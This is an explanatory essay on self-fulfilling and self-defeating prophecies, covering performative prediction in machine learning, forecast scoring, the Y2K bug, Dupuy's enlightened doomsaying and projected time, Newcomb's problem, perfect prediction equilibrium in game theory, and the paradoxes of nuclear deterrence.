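Computer scientists took up the problem when they noticed that machine-learning systems change the behaviour they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues called such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In one of their examples, a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is "performatively stable" if it is the best fit to the data that people produce in response to it, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. This is a version of the 1954 fixed point for models that make many individual predictions.

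They added a way to find the fixed point without knowing R beforehand, by publishing a forecast, observing the result, correcting the forecast and repeating. In the flooding town, announcing 90 percent produces a risk of 18 percent. Announcing 18 percent the next winter produces a risk of 75.6 percent, and announcing that produces a risk of about 30 percent. The forecasts alternate between too high and too low, but each error is four fifths the size of the previous one, so they converge on 50 percent.

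This works because the reaction is mild. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the data don't shift too much when the model changes. For a single probability scored by its squared error, this means that a one-point change in the forecast must move the risk by less than one point. If the risk were 1.1 − 1.2p, kept between 0 and 1, a correct forecast of 50 percent would still exist, but a forecaster who began at 90 percent would soon alternate between 0 and 100 percent. They also gave an example like the yes-or-no flood, in which no stable prediction exists and retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

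For years most researchers assumed that people's reactions change gradually as the forecast changes. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, dropped this assumption by letting the forecaster choose among forecasts at random. If the town acts at 50 percent, he can toss a coin each winter and announce either 49 or 50 percent. In the long run his forecasts average 49.5 percent and the town floods in about half of all winters, so his average forecast is almost exactly right. Perdomo proved that forecasters can always find such a randomised rule for outcomes within fixed limits, however abruptly people react.

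Perdomo's guarantee covers only tests that vary smoothly with the forecast, and these can't separate a 49 percent forecast from a 50 percent one. Anyone who sorts the winters by forecast will see floods in nine out of ten of those with a 49 percent forecast and one out of ten of those with a 50 percent forecast. With the coin, the town also floods in half of all winters, whereas announcing 50 percent every time would have reduced that to one in ten.

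Perdomo points out that a forecast can meet this standard and still be nearly useless. In his example, the true probability is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50 percent or lower, and one point below it when the forecast is higher. A forecaster who chooses at random between 50 percent and a number just above it passes every smooth test. Yet his average squared error is about 0.25, the largest possible in this setting. Announcing either 0 or 100 percent would reduce it to 0.01. Squared error also doesn't distinguish between these two forecasts when the event is a disaster, even though announcing 0 makes the disaster almost impossible and announcing 100 percent makes it almost certain.

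Accuracy therefore can't be a doomsayer's only aim. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a forecaster can predict well, by learning how the world currently behaves or by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) also treats accuracy and influence as separate aims, and gives the example of a doctor who predicts an illness in order to prevent it. Noah's prophecy is similar, since the carpenter who comes to his door wants to make it false.

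Two papers from 2026 extend the mathematics. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* shows that a broad class of standard learning algorithms reaches stability, including any whose average loss, over time, becomes no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* is about how to find stable mixtures, in which the forecaster draws a model at random before each prediction, without trying out many models on the public. These mixtures do not require people to react weakly or smoothly.

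All these methods learn by letting people react and recording what happens. This works for loans, traffic and even yearly floods, but nobody can repeatedly observe the same irreversible catastrophe. The basic theory also assumes that the same prediction always produces the same reaction, a simplification that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list. A town that has prepared for three floods that never came will probably react less to a fourth prediction.

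### Scoring a warning and scoring a forecast

People who argue over whether a prophet was right are often judging different statements. In the town that reacts gradually, one forecaster could truthfully give three different numbers.

A forecaster could issue a conditional warning that a town's flood risk is 90 percent if nobody prepares. As with Dupuy's traffic report, if everyone prepares and no flood comes, that neither refutes nor confirms the warning. Checking it requires finding similar towns that did nothing or building a good enough model of this one.

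He could instead write an unconditional forecast and keep it in a sealed envelope. Such a forecast is the easiest kind to check because it can't affect the result. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a flood and 0 for none. Lower scores are better. One winter is weak evidence about a probability, so he needs a long series of forecasts. The right number depends on what everyone else has heard. If nobody has said anything in public, he should write 0.9, but if somebody has just announced certain disaster, he should write 0.1.

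Finally, he could announce an unconditional forecast to the whole town. It has to match the risk after people react, so the right number is 0.5. Anyone can compare the forecast with what happens, but the comparison measures his knowledge of the townspeople as well as of floods. Scoring him this way also penalizes him for helping. If he announces 1 and the risk falls to 10 percent, his expected Brier score is 0.9. If he announces 0.5, it is 0.25, and lower scores are better. If he cared only about his score, he would announce 0.5 and leave the town with a much greater risk of flooding.

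If Noah expected his announcement in the city to work, the probability of disaster in his own envelope would have been much lower than the one he gave the crowd. He could avoid this mismatch by announcing the fixed point, but "there is an even chance that you will all die" would move people less than "you are dead".

### The year 2000 bug

A doomsayer whose warning prevents a disaster can look like a fool. Dupuy adds that the preventive work looks useless too, because a catastrophe that never happened still seems impossible. The best-known modern case is the year 2000 computer bug. Many older programs stored years as two digits and would read 00 as 1900. Through the late 1990s engineers warned of failures in banking, power supply and transport, and some commentators predicted general collapse. Governments and companies spent what is usually estimated at hundreds of billions of dollars on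 repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the warnings had been a hoax.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the quiet night alone. Suppose someone thought beforehand that the bug was equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. Suppose a dangerous bug had a 90 percent chance of passing quietly after repairs, and a harmless one was sure to. By Bayes' rule, the quiet night lowers the probability that the bug was dangerous only from 50 percent to 0.9/(0.9 + 1), or about 47 percent. If nobody had made repairs, and a dangerous bug then had only a 10 percent chance of passing quietly, the same night would have lowered the probability to about 9 percent, so the useful evidence comes from places that did little to fix the bug.

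Sceptics of the Y2K repairs, among them the Australian economist John Quiggin, point out that Italy and South Korea spent far less than the United States and also had little trouble, as did many American schools and small firms. Defenders of the repairs reply that these places depended less on old custom-built software, and that their commercial software often came from suppliers who had already fixed it.

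Unlike most prophets, the engineers could also test their warnings before the predicted disaster. They set a computer's clock forward to 2000 to see what would happen if nobody repaired it. Some programs failed these tests, and a few faults still caused errors in 2000. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The warnings about particular systems were therefore true. The predictions of general collapse have no such support, and the experience of the late starters suggests that at least some repairs could have waited until something broke. So the bug was partly an averted disaster and partly a false alarm, and it took evidence from individual systems and unprepared countries to tell the two apart.

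A doomsayer who claims to have prevented a disaster has to show that it would have happened without his warning. Otherwise he can say he was right if the disaster comes and that he prevented it if it doesn't. Merton saw a similar trick in self-fulfilling prophecies, where the prophet cites the actual course of events as proof that he was right from the start. Showing that a disaster would have happened is even harder for Dupuy, because in projected time a disaster that never happens was never possible.

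## What is projected time, and how does it change rational choice?

Dupuy wants a prophecy of disaster that stays true and still moves people to act. To make this possible, he replaces the ordinary picture of time, which also changes what counts as a rational choice.

Dupuy calls the ordinary picture of time "occurring time" and draws it as a decision tree. A town deciding whether to build a sea wall is at a fork, with one branch where it builds the wall and another where it doesn't. Only one branch will become real, but the other will always have been possible. If the town builds the wall and no flood comes, it will always be true that a flood could have come. Preventing something means taking a branch where it doesn't happen. The past is the trunk, which is the same whichever branch the town takes.

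Dupuy draws projected time as a loop in which people anticipate a future and bring it about by reacting to it. There are no alternative futures, so an event that belongs to neither the present nor the future is impossible. Dupuy accepts the surprising result that nobody can prevent anything. A town has a reason to stop a flood only if the flood is possible. If its flood wall works, the flood never happens, so it was never possible and the town has prevented nothing.

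Sea walls still hold back water in projected time, but a town can't justify its wall in the usual way, by pointing to the flood that would otherwise have come.

Prediction also changes. Projected time has no unrealised branch for a conditional warning to describe, so a forecaster has to look for a fixed point, which Dupuy describes as the point where people's expectation of the future coincides with the future they cause. The 50 percent forecast for the flooding town is an example. Dupuy thinks the biblical prophets did something similar, because they knew their words would affect events yet spoke of those events as already written.

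### Freedom in a fixed future

Dupuy holds that people can choose freely even if the future is fixed. The mathematician Fourny gives a clearer version of this answer than Dupuy does in *Contingent free choice* (2019), which distinguishes two definitions of freedom. A choice is independently free if everything it could not causally affect, including the whole past, would have been the same whatever the person had chosen. A choice is contingently free if the person could have chosen otherwise, even if a good predictor would then have predicted otherwise.

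A woman's old friend always knows what she will order in a restaurant. Tonight the friend expects fish, and the woman orders fish. Nobody forced her, and she could have ordered lamb, but in that case her friend would have expected lamb. She is completely predictable and still free in the contingent sense. Projected time needs only this contingent freedom, while occurring time goes with independent freedom.

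This doesn't yet fit with Dupuy's claim that whatever doesn't happen is impossible, because she couldn't have ordered lamb if that was impossible. Dupuy answers that the truth of a claim about possibility depends on when somebody makes it. Before a catastrophe happens, he writes, it is possible that it won't. Once it happens, it "begins to have always been necessary", and its absence begins to have always been impossible. *Diabolical Diagramming* explains that this indexing to moments keeps the theory consistent.

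The drawback is that people are free only with respect to the future. On the evening of the flood, the town's survivors could not truthfully tell their council that it might have built a wall, because by then the flood had always been necessary. Fourny's definition avoids this problem because it stays true afterwards that the person could have chosen otherwise. His definition seems better for a philosopher who wants people to fear what their descendants will say about them.

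### The Master Argument

The idea that nothing is possible except what is or will be real is more than two thousand years old. Diodorus Cronus, a Greek philosopher who died around 284 BCE, defended it with what became known as the Master Argument. According to the Stoic philosopher Epictetus, the argument turned on three claims that cannot all be true:

- Everything past and true is necessary.
- Nothing impossible follows from something possible.
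- Something is possible that neither is true nor will be.

Diodorus accepted that past truths are necessary and that nothing impossible follows from something possible, so he denied that there are unrealised possibilities. *The Master Argument of Diodorus Cronus* (1992) points out that the surviving accounts are too sketchy to show whether his argument was valid, so how he reached the contradiction has to be reconstructed. One common version supposes that no sea battle will take place tomorrow. It was then already true yesterday that there would be no battle, and because that truth now belongs to the past, it is necessary. A battle tomorrow would mean that yesterday's truth had been false, which is impossible. Since nothing impossible follows from something possible, the battle was never possible.

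The argument's weak step is to treat "yesterday it was true that there would be no battle" as an ordinary fact about the past, like yesterday's weather. The statement is in the past tense, but its content is about tomorrow. The argument also depends on time being a single line. If time branches, nothing had settled yesterday whether there would be a battle, so there was no such truth to become necessary. The argument therefore can't refute occurring time without assuming that occurring time is wrong.

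In a note to his Stanford paper, Dupuy says that projected time required him to find a new solution to Diodorus's problem, and he refers readers to the philosopher Jules Vuillemin. He doesn't present projected time as a refutation of Diodorus. *Jules Vuillemin on the Aristotelian Notion of the Possible* (Rahman, 2020) recounts that Vuillemin used his reconstruction of Diodorus's argument to classify philosophical systems. Dupuy agrees with Diodorus that there are no unrealised possibilities. But he seems to depart from ancient fatalism by loosening the claim that the past is necessary, because in projected time the past would have been different if people were now acting differently.

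### Dependence without causation

Dupuy relies on the difference between causal and counterfactual dependence, and doesn't think anyone can change the past. One thing depends counterfactually on another if it would have been different had the other been different, whether or not the other caused it. *Diabolical Diagramming* gives the example of its author, who is writing in Ankara. If he were in New York now, he could not have been in Ankara a second ago, because nobody travels that fast. So where he was a second ago depends counterfactually on where he is now, even though being in Ankara now did not cause him to be there a second ago.

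On the philosopher David Lewis's standard account of such statements, "If A had happened, Q would have been true" holds when Q is true in the possible world most like ours among those where A happens. Lewis thought the most similar worlds normally share our past for as long as possible, which rules out most claims that the past would have been different if a later event had been different. Dupuy can reply that where there is an excellent predictor, the most similar world is one where the predictor is still right, even if that means a slightly different past.

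Projected time goes further and makes the future counterfactually independent of the present, meaning that the future would have been the same whatever people did. Dupuy's example is Oedipus, who kills his father and marries his mother even though his parents abandon him and he later flees the people he takes for his parents. But it is hard to see how people could cause such a future. *Diabolical Diagramming* lists this among the puzzles Dupuy leaves open. For Lewis, who defined causes through counterfactuals, the idea of causing such a future comes close to a contradiction.

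The most charitable reading is that Dupuy is describing a way of reasoning. Someone deliberating in projected time first takes a particular future as given, as Oedipus should have done with the one the oracle foretold. She then asks what she would do if she expected that future, and whether those actions would still bring it about. If they wouldn't, it was never the real future, and she tries another. She holds the future fixed only to work out her response, then uses causal reasoning to check whether that response would produce it. This reading is less dramatic than the story of Oedipus, but it is how the mathematical version of the theory works.

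### Newcomb's problem

Dupuy arrived at these ideas through a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb. A player faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds 1,000 dollars and an opaque one that holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already forecast her choice, and he put the million in the opaque box only if he expected her to take that box alone. In Fourny's version, the predictor has been right in all thousand games played so far.

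| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Those who take both boxes compare the figures within each column. The million is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and either way taking both brings her 1,000 dollars more. Those who take one box point out that an accurate predictor leaves only two likely results, a million for taking one box and a thousand for taking both. He doesn't need to be very accurate. If he is right with probability p whatever she chooses, one box is worth 1,000,000p dollars on average and both are worth 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p, so one box is worth more once p is above 50.05 percent.

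Dupuy holds that both answers to Newcomb's problem are rational. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) explains that both kinds of player may agree that the predictor will be right, but they disagree about what would have happened had they chosen differently. The player who takes both boxes and finds 1,000 dollars thinks that if she had left the transparent box, the opaque one would still have been empty and she would have gone home with nothing. The player who takes one box and finds a million thinks that if she had taken both, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would have gone home with 1,000. Each maximises her winnings, given what she believes about the past.

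This is a good diagnosis of why the dispute has gone on so long, but it doesn't show that the two beliefs are equally good. They concern the same predictor and the same boxes, and it can't be true both that the opaque box would have been empty and that it would have held a million. Decision theorists still argue over which belief a rational person should hold. Dupuy has shown, though, that a person can take one box without believing in backwards causation.

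### Players who foresee each other

Few people meet a perfect predictor, but people constantly try to predict what those they deal with will do. In 2000 Dupuy suggested that one could build a theory of games on the one-boxer's reasoning, and conjectured that its solutions would have attractive properties. Fourny and colleagues proved the conjecture fifteen years later. Their perfect prediction equilibrium is the outcome that players still reach when they all foresee it and know that the others do too.

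The assurance game, a simple model of trust, illustrates the idea. Peter moves first and can refuse to deal with Mary, in which case both get 0. If he trusts her, Mary can keep her side of the bargain, which gives each of them 1, or cheat, which gives her 2 and leaves Peter with −1. With Peter's result first, the possible outcomes are (0,0), (1,1) and (−1,2).

Standard game theory solves this by backward induction, which starts with the last move. If Mary gets to choose, she will take 2 rather than 1. Peter foresees this and refuses, so the game ends at (0,0), although both would prefer (1,1).

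Players who perfectly predict each other start with the first move and ask which outcomes they could foresee and still reach. They could not foresee (−1,2), because Peter would respond to that prediction by refusing, which would prevent the outcome. Fourny and colleagues compare this to the grandfather paradox, in which a time traveller causes his grandfather's death and so is never born to make the journey. Once the players rule out (−1,2), Peter chooses between payoffs of 0 and 1, so he trusts Mary. She then has only one consistent option, and the game ends at (1,1).

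Mary reasons like someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem. If she had been going to cheat, Peter would have known and would never have trusted her, so she would have no choice to make now. A standard game theorist replies that Peter *has* trusted her, and that she still gets 2 by cheating and only 1 by cooperating.

### The two principles and what they prove

The solution uses two rules. The preemption principle eliminates an outcome if a player on the way to it could switch to a branch where every remaining outcome is better for that player. Under the rational choice principle, a player takes a branch if every outcome left on it is better for that player than every outcome left elsewhere.

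Players often have to apply preemption several times before they can choose. In one example, Peter has a left branch that can give him 1 or −1 and a right branch that can give him 0, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and Mary's later moves affect which he gets. Everything on the right beats −1, so he would never go left to get −1, and the players strike it out. The left branch now guarantees him 1, which beats 0, so they strike out the 0 on the right. Every remaining outcome on the right beats 1, so Peter goes right. The players repeat the procedure at the next move.

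Fourny and colleagues proved that a game has exactly one perfect prediction equilibrium if it is finite, has no chance moves, and has players who see every earlier move and are never indifferent between two outcomes. In their proof, the outcome that a player likes best at any move survives, because striking it out would require something better. Survivors also can't remain on two branches, because the worst of them would be worse than everything left on the other branch, so the preemption principle would already have removed it. One branch is therefore left at every move, and the players follow it to a single outcome.

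They also proved that the outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would be better for one player without being worse for another. Suppose another outcome were better for both Peter and Mary. The players must have struck it out because one of them could guarantee something better. The equilibrium survived the same test, so it gives that player at least as much as the guarantee, and therefore more than the struck-out outcome. This contradicts the assumption that the struck-out outcome was better for both.

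A Pareto-optimal outcome can still be bad for one of the players, and the equilibrium under perfect prediction does not always improve on backward induction for everybody. Suppose that in the assurance game Mary gets 1 if Peter refuses and 0 if she keeps the bargain, with the other payoffs unchanged. Backward induction still leads Peter to refuse, so Mary gets 1. Under perfect prediction, the players still strike out her cheating, Peter trusts her, and she gets 0, her worst result in the game, even though she could have taken 2 by cheating. In the original game the one-boxer's reasoning looks like ordinary decency rewarded, but here it is much harder to see why a self-interested Mary would follow it.

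The theory does have one clear advantage over backward induction. Its perfect prediction equilibrium doesn't depend on what rational players would do at points they never reach. In the take-or-leave game, a referee adds a dollar at a time to a pot, and two players take turns either taking the pot, which ends the game, or leaving it. Under backward induction, the first player takes the first dollar. He reasons from how rational players would behave late in the game, although rational players would never get there. If he left the first dollar, the other player would have evidence that he doesn't reason by backward induction. Game theorists call this the backward induction paradox. Under the perfect prediction equilibrium, in a five-dollar version where the loser's consolation prize also grows, the players leave the pot until the last move, and the first player gets $5 instead of $1.

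Hardly anyone predicts others perfectly. Fourny (2018), in *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium*, calls a related assumption, that players know each other's strategies in every possible world, "outrageously unrealistic". He replies, crediting Dupuy, that players need only believe that they predict each other, because their beliefs guide their choices. This matters for enlightened doomsaying, which also works through belief. But everyone has to share the belief. If Peter thinks Mary reasons as he does and she is an ordinary two-boxer, he trusts her and loses 1.

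### Players who move at the same time

In many of the situations that worry Dupuy, no one moves first. Countries, for example, set their carbon emissions more or less at the same time. Fourny (2017) extended the theory to simultaneous games in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*. The best-known example of such a game is the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, they get 2 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Under standard theory, each player should defect, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

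Fourny's method eliminates every outcome that gives a player less than that player could guarantee alone. Defecting guarantees at least 1, so the method first eliminates the two outcomes in which one player gets 0, leaving (1,1) and (2,2). Among those, a player who cooperates gets 2, so the method also eliminates (1,1), and both players cooperate. The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter had reached the same answer for symmetric games in 1983 with what he called superrationality. He argued that perfectly rational players in identical positions must reach the same conclusion, so they should choose the action that is best for them when they all take it.

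In simultaneous games, however, the procedure sometimes eliminates every outcome, leaving no equilibrium. When an equilibrium exists, it is unique and Pareto optimal. Fourny (2019), in *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime*, also found at most one equilibrium in games where players see only some of each other's moves. Similarly, the flood forecaster who may say only "flood" or "no flood" has no forecast that would remain correct once published.

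The strongest theorem guarantees a consistent future only for players who move in turn, see everything and face no chance events. Climate policy meets none of these conditions, and disasters are largely a matter of chance. The mathematics shows that projected time is coherent in a well-defined class of games, but not that humanity's future contains a fixed point for people to find.

### Planning on a shared future

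Dupuy's best real example of projected time is French economic planning, not a disaster. Pierre Massé ran France's national planning office from 1959 to 1966, and it set economic targets for several years ahead. Officials worked out the targets with employers and trade unions, and private firms were mostly free to ignore them. The economist Roger Guesnerie, whom Dupuy quotes, describes the aim as an image of the future "sufficiently optimistic to be desirable" and credible enough to set off the actions that would make it real.

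Suppose steelmakers will build a new mill only if they expect carmakers to expand, and carmakers will expand only if they expect plenty of steel. If both expect stagnation, neither invests and the economy stagnates, but if both expect growth, both invest and it grows. Each expectation is self-fulfilling, so a plan that both industries believe can move them from stagnation to growth. But if the planners announce more growth than the mills and factories could produce, the forecast fails, and firms will trust the next plan less.

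Dupuy's claim that Guesnerie's description makes sense only in projected time seems wrong. An economist would call this a coordination problem with two equilibria and describe it in occurring time, where growth would have been slower if firms had ignored the plan. The planners presumably believed this too, or they would have had no reason to publish the plan. The French growth record doesn't show how well the method worked, because West Germany also grew fast in those years without a comparable plan.

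The example does show that people can treat a future as fixed while knowing that they are making it. Dupuy finds the same attitude towards official forecasts of elections, inflation and growth, which people discuss as if the outcomes were already fixed. He includes traffic forecasts, although he also uses traffic reports as his example of an ordinary conditional warning. The same broadcast can apparently fit either picture of time, depending on whether listeners take it as a fact to plan around or as advice to avoid the road.

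A plan like Massé's also needs agreement. Dupuy says that people need a shared conception of the future to coordinate, but *Diabolical Diagramming* objects that those who profit from fossil fuels have little reason to share his. The French planners could at least offer everyone a future they wanted, whereas a doomsayer has to coordinate people around one that nobody wants. If they all foresaw that future and could stop it, they would rule it out, just as Peter rules out Mary's cheating. Dupuy agrees that a catastrophe that is certain can't be the fixed point, so he adds a small chance of accident to the fixed future.

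### A metaphysics chosen for its usefulness

Dupuy defends projected time as useful, not as the true account of time. According to *Diabolical Diagramming*, he told a Stanford audience in 2013 that a metaphysics has to be consistent and should be "not true, but useful" for the problem at hand. He thinks occurring time is useless against catastrophe because it encourages people to believe there will always be some branch in which they escape. He compares his choice to the mathematician Henri Poincaré's view of geometry. Poincaré wrote in 1898 that people prefer one geometry to another because it is more convenient, not because it is truer. Fourny similarly calls the new theory of games "non-Nashian", after the mathematician John Nash, by analogy with non-Euclidean geometry.

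The comparison with geometry partly supports Dupuy, because it suggests that occurring time is one framework among several and that someone who reasons in another need not be confused. But physicists considered more than convenience when they chose a geometry. Poincaré expected them always to find Euclid's the most convenient, yet they adopted a curved geometry after Einstein built his theory of gravity on it and the theory correctly predicted how far starlight bends near the sun. The equivalent test for projected time would be whether people who adopt it avert more disasters than people who don't.

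A surveyor can use Euclid's geometry to lay out a field without believing that the earth is flat, and her measurements will be good enough. Projected time, however, is supposed to overcome disbelief, so it helps only people who take it seriously, and someone who adopts it because it is useful knows that this is the reason. Fourny and colleagues suggest that sceptics could still benefit from the equilibrium by writing its outcome into a contract. Peter and Mary could then reach (1,1) without believing anything unusual about time. But the contract has to be enforceable, and if a court will punish Mary for cheating, Peter can trust her in occurring time too.

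## How can a catastrophe be fated and still be averted?

In projected time, a doomsayer has to announce a future that stays true after people have reacted to it. Dupuy explains why that future can't be the catastrophe itself. If people believe in the catastrophe and act on their belief, it doesn't happen, and then there was never a catastrophe in the future for them to believe in. A catastrophe that deterred people perfectly would be "self-obliterating". *Diabolical Diagramming* gives another of his reasons, that people who think a disaster will come whatever they do may decide to do nothing.

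*Diabolical Diagramming* also asks why Dupuy doesn't fix a future without the catastrophe. The likely answer is that people who felt sure of their safety would take no precautions, and the catastrophe would come. So neither certain disaster nor certain safety is a fixed point, and the flood forecaster had the same problem when he could say only "flood" or "no flood".

The contradiction arises only in projected time. A guard dog can keep burglars away for ten years without biting anyone, because they know that it would bite. In occurring time, the bite is a possibility that never becomes real, so deterrence can succeed completely without contradiction. Dupuy's projected time has no unrealised possibilities, so if the dog will never bite, the burglars have nothing to fear.

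Dupuy and his readers offer three answers. One leaves a small chance of accident in the fixed future, another treats a moment after the catastrophe as fixed, and the third keeps the catastrophe certain but postpones it indefinitely.

### Barring an accident

Dupuy starts from Guesnerie's description of French planning, in which officials sought an image of the future attractive and credible enough that people would act to bring it about. A doomsayer would want an image repulsive and credible enough that people would act to prevent it, but if they succeeded, the image would be false. Dupuy fixes this problem by adding the words "barring an accident", so that the catastrophe remains in the future as an accident with a small probability, which he calls epsilon (ε).

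Dupuy says that deterrence works with probability 1 − ε *because* it fails with probability ε. Without the "because", this is trivial, since the two probabilities must add up to 1. He means that the remaining chance of disaster frightens people into the efforts that usually prevent it. Deterrence works 99 percent of the time if ε is 1 percent and 99.9 percent of the time if ε is 0.1 percent, but he points out that it doesn't work at all if ε is zero, because the future then contains nothing to fear.

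Something similar happens when vaccination has nearly eliminated measles. Some parents stop fearing the disease and skip the vaccine, and outbreaks return. Dupuy (2021), in *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, notes that criminal law also needs some breaches, so that everyone can see the consequences. But vaccination and criminal law rely on people's memory of past failures, and the fear fades gradually as failures become rarer. Nobody can learn about nuclear war this way, because even one failure would be catastrophic. The fear has to come instead from Dupuy's accident, which lies in the future.

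Dupuy insists that the accident is "actual", written into the future like a slip of the pen, rather than one of two alternative futures. The future must therefore contain both the catastrophe and its absence, and he compares this to a quantum superposition, in which a particle is in two states at once.

Physicists talk about superposition because ordinary probabilities can't explain some experimental results. When they send electrons one at a time towards a barrier with two slits, the electrons gradually form a pattern of bands on a screen behind it. Some spots that electrons reach when only one slit is open get almost none when both are open. With ordinary probabilities, opening a second slit should only add to the chance of an electron reaching a given spot. Physicists explain the pattern with quantities called amplitudes, which can cancel each other out.

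Dupuy's two outcomes have probabilities but no amplitudes, and they don't interfere. His advice would be the same if ε were an ordinary 1 percent chance. The quantum analogy does convey his view that the uncertainty is in the world and is not ignorance that research could remove, but it is simpler to call this objective chance.

A later version of the idea brings Dupuy even closer to occurring time. *MAD Thinking*, Bryar's review of two of his books, quotes him as saying that people must think of the future as "a conjunction of states". The present eventually selects one of them, which then turns out to have been necessary all along. A diagram of this would probably be a fork. It differs from occurring time in what people can say afterwards, because the state that the present didn't select becomes one that was always impossible. Beforehand, when people have to decide what to do, both pictures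 show two outcomes and no way to tell which will come.

Dupuy also appeals to tragedy. When Meursault, the narrator of Albert Camus's *The Stranger*, shoots a man on an Algerian beach, the killing seems both accidental and inevitable. Readers do experience such stories this way, but the sense of inevitability usually comes from knowing or guessing the ending. People facing a catastrophe that hasn't happened are not in that position.

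### Looking back from a later date

The future perfect offers a different answer. *Reasoning the Disaster* (Simmons, 2016) distinguishes a prediction, which places an event in the future, from the future perfect, in which a speaker imagines, as Noah did, a still later time when the event is past.

*Diabolical Diagramming* explains this using three moments: the present, the catastrophe, and a later date by which the catastrophe will have happened. Suppose that in 2030 a town council says, "By 2050, the flood will necessarily have happened." The council fixes the first and last moments but not when the flood occurs between them. If no flood has happened by 2050, the statement becomes false. But it was still true in 2030, because on Dupuy's theory the truth of a statement about necessity depends on when somebody makes it. A prophecy can therefore be true when it is made even if the predicted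 event never happens, so Jonah needn't have been a false prophet.

*Diabolical Diagramming* concludes that this makes the model logically consistent. There is no contradiction in calling a sentence true at one time and false at another. "It is raining" can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday because it is about the weather on a different day each time. But the council's sentence is about the same twenty years whether people judge it in 2030 or in 2050, and those years contain no flood. So it is unclear what could have made it true in 2030.

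One answer is that in 2030 the town was heading for a flood and would have had one if nobody had acted. This is sensible, but it is an ordinary conditional warning, which Dupuy wanted to replace. If he rejects this answer, he has to accept that something can be necessary and still not happen, and it is hard to see why anyone should fear that kind of necessity.

The proposal also fits badly with Dupuy's claim that a catastrophe becomes necessary only when it occurs. If he is right, the flood isn't yet necessary in 2030, and the council's sentence is false from the start.

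*Diabolical Diagramming* also raises a practical problem by asking whether people who reach 2050 safely must announce a new catastrophe for a later date. They would have a record of a future they had called fixed but that never came, which looks a lot like a branch they didn't take. A second announcement would probably be harder to believe.

The future perfect is more convincing as an exercise in imagination. Guggenberger (2017) says in *Enlightened Doomsaying* that someone looking back after the catastrophe will inevitably ask what people could have done to prevent it. That is a useful question for a council to ask in 2030, but it makes better sense in occurring time, because survivors in projected time could only answer "nothing".

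### Putting it off

The simplest way to reconcile fate with action is to say that the catastrophe is certain, but people can delay it. *Diabolical Diagramming* calls this a "toy" version of enlightened doomsaying. The prophet names no date, so he is never wrong, and people have to stay alert because the catastrophe will arrive soon after they relax. Dupuy has similarly written of fate forgetting people for a very long time, though not for ever.

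Human death works like this. Everyone knows that they will die, and most people still look both ways before crossing the road. Certainty doesn't make caution pointless, because the date matters. This version is consistent, and it answers the fatalist well. But it only allows the catastrophe to be delayed, so a doomsayer who adopts it has to admit that the catastrophe will eventually happen.

In the introduction to *The War That Must Not Occur*, his book on nuclear war, Dupuy goes further and says that people may have the power to postpone catastrophe for ever (*ad vitam aeternam*). That brings back the contradiction. If people postpone an event for ever, it never happens, so in projected time it was never possible, let alone fated.

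The same is true in ordinary probability. If the risk of nuclear war is 1 percent every year, the chance of at least one war is about 63 percent over a century and more than 99 percent over five centuries. War is then practically certain in the long run but unlikely in any particular year, and in this sense it is both fated and avoidable for now. If people instead halve the risk every year, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent to 0.25 percent and so on, the total chance of war never exceeds 2 percent. They then have a real chance of postponing war forever, but only because it is no longer fated.

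This suggests that lowering the yearly risk is a reasonable goal. A 2018 letter in Inference complained that Dupuy's approach to nuclear weapons, like the strategists', concludes that people are stuck with the danger forever. A doomsayer who counts every year without war as a success may well overlook the difference between holding a risk steady and reducing it.

### Weapons that nobody would use

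Nuclear war is Dupuy's model for the whole method. Under mutually assured destruction, each of two countries can destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither gains by attacking first. In the pure form of the policy, each country also leaves itself undefended against missiles, which assures the other that its retaliation would get through.

The weakness is that the threat to retaliate isn't credible. Suppose a surprise attack has destroyed half of a country. Its president had promised to strike back, but doing so would invite another attack on the half that is left. A rational president wouldn't keep the promise, and a rational enemy would know this, so the promise shouldn't deter anyone. Mary has the same problem in the assurance game, where she wants Peter to believe she will make a last move that she has no reason to make.

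*Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) examines the morality of such threats by imagining a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because spies would discover a bluff. Retaliating would be wrong because it would kill millions of innocent people. According to a principle that Kavka traces in writers from Abelard to Kant, intending to do something wrong is also wrong. Kavka argues instead that it can be right to intend what it would be wrong to do, because in this case forming the intention would very probably save an enormous number of lives, with only a small risk that the nation would ever act on it.

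Kavka also argued that someone rational and good who knows of conclusive reasons not to retaliate can't sincerely intend to, even if having the intention would save the world. She could form it only by becoming less rational or less good. Kavka thought few real situations would be quite like this, since bluffing usually has a fair chance of working.

Kavka called deterrent intentions "self-stultifying" because, if they succeed, the occasion to carry them out never arises. This resembles Dupuy's self-obliterating catastrophe, and Dupuy complains that the term names the enigma without explaining it. But "if you attack, we will retaliate" is conditional, like a traffic warning, and it doesn't become false because nobody attacks. Kavka's puzzle is whether a good person can sincerely make such a threat, while Dupuy's is whether an unconditional prophecy, such as Noah telling his neighbours that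 they are dead, can be true.

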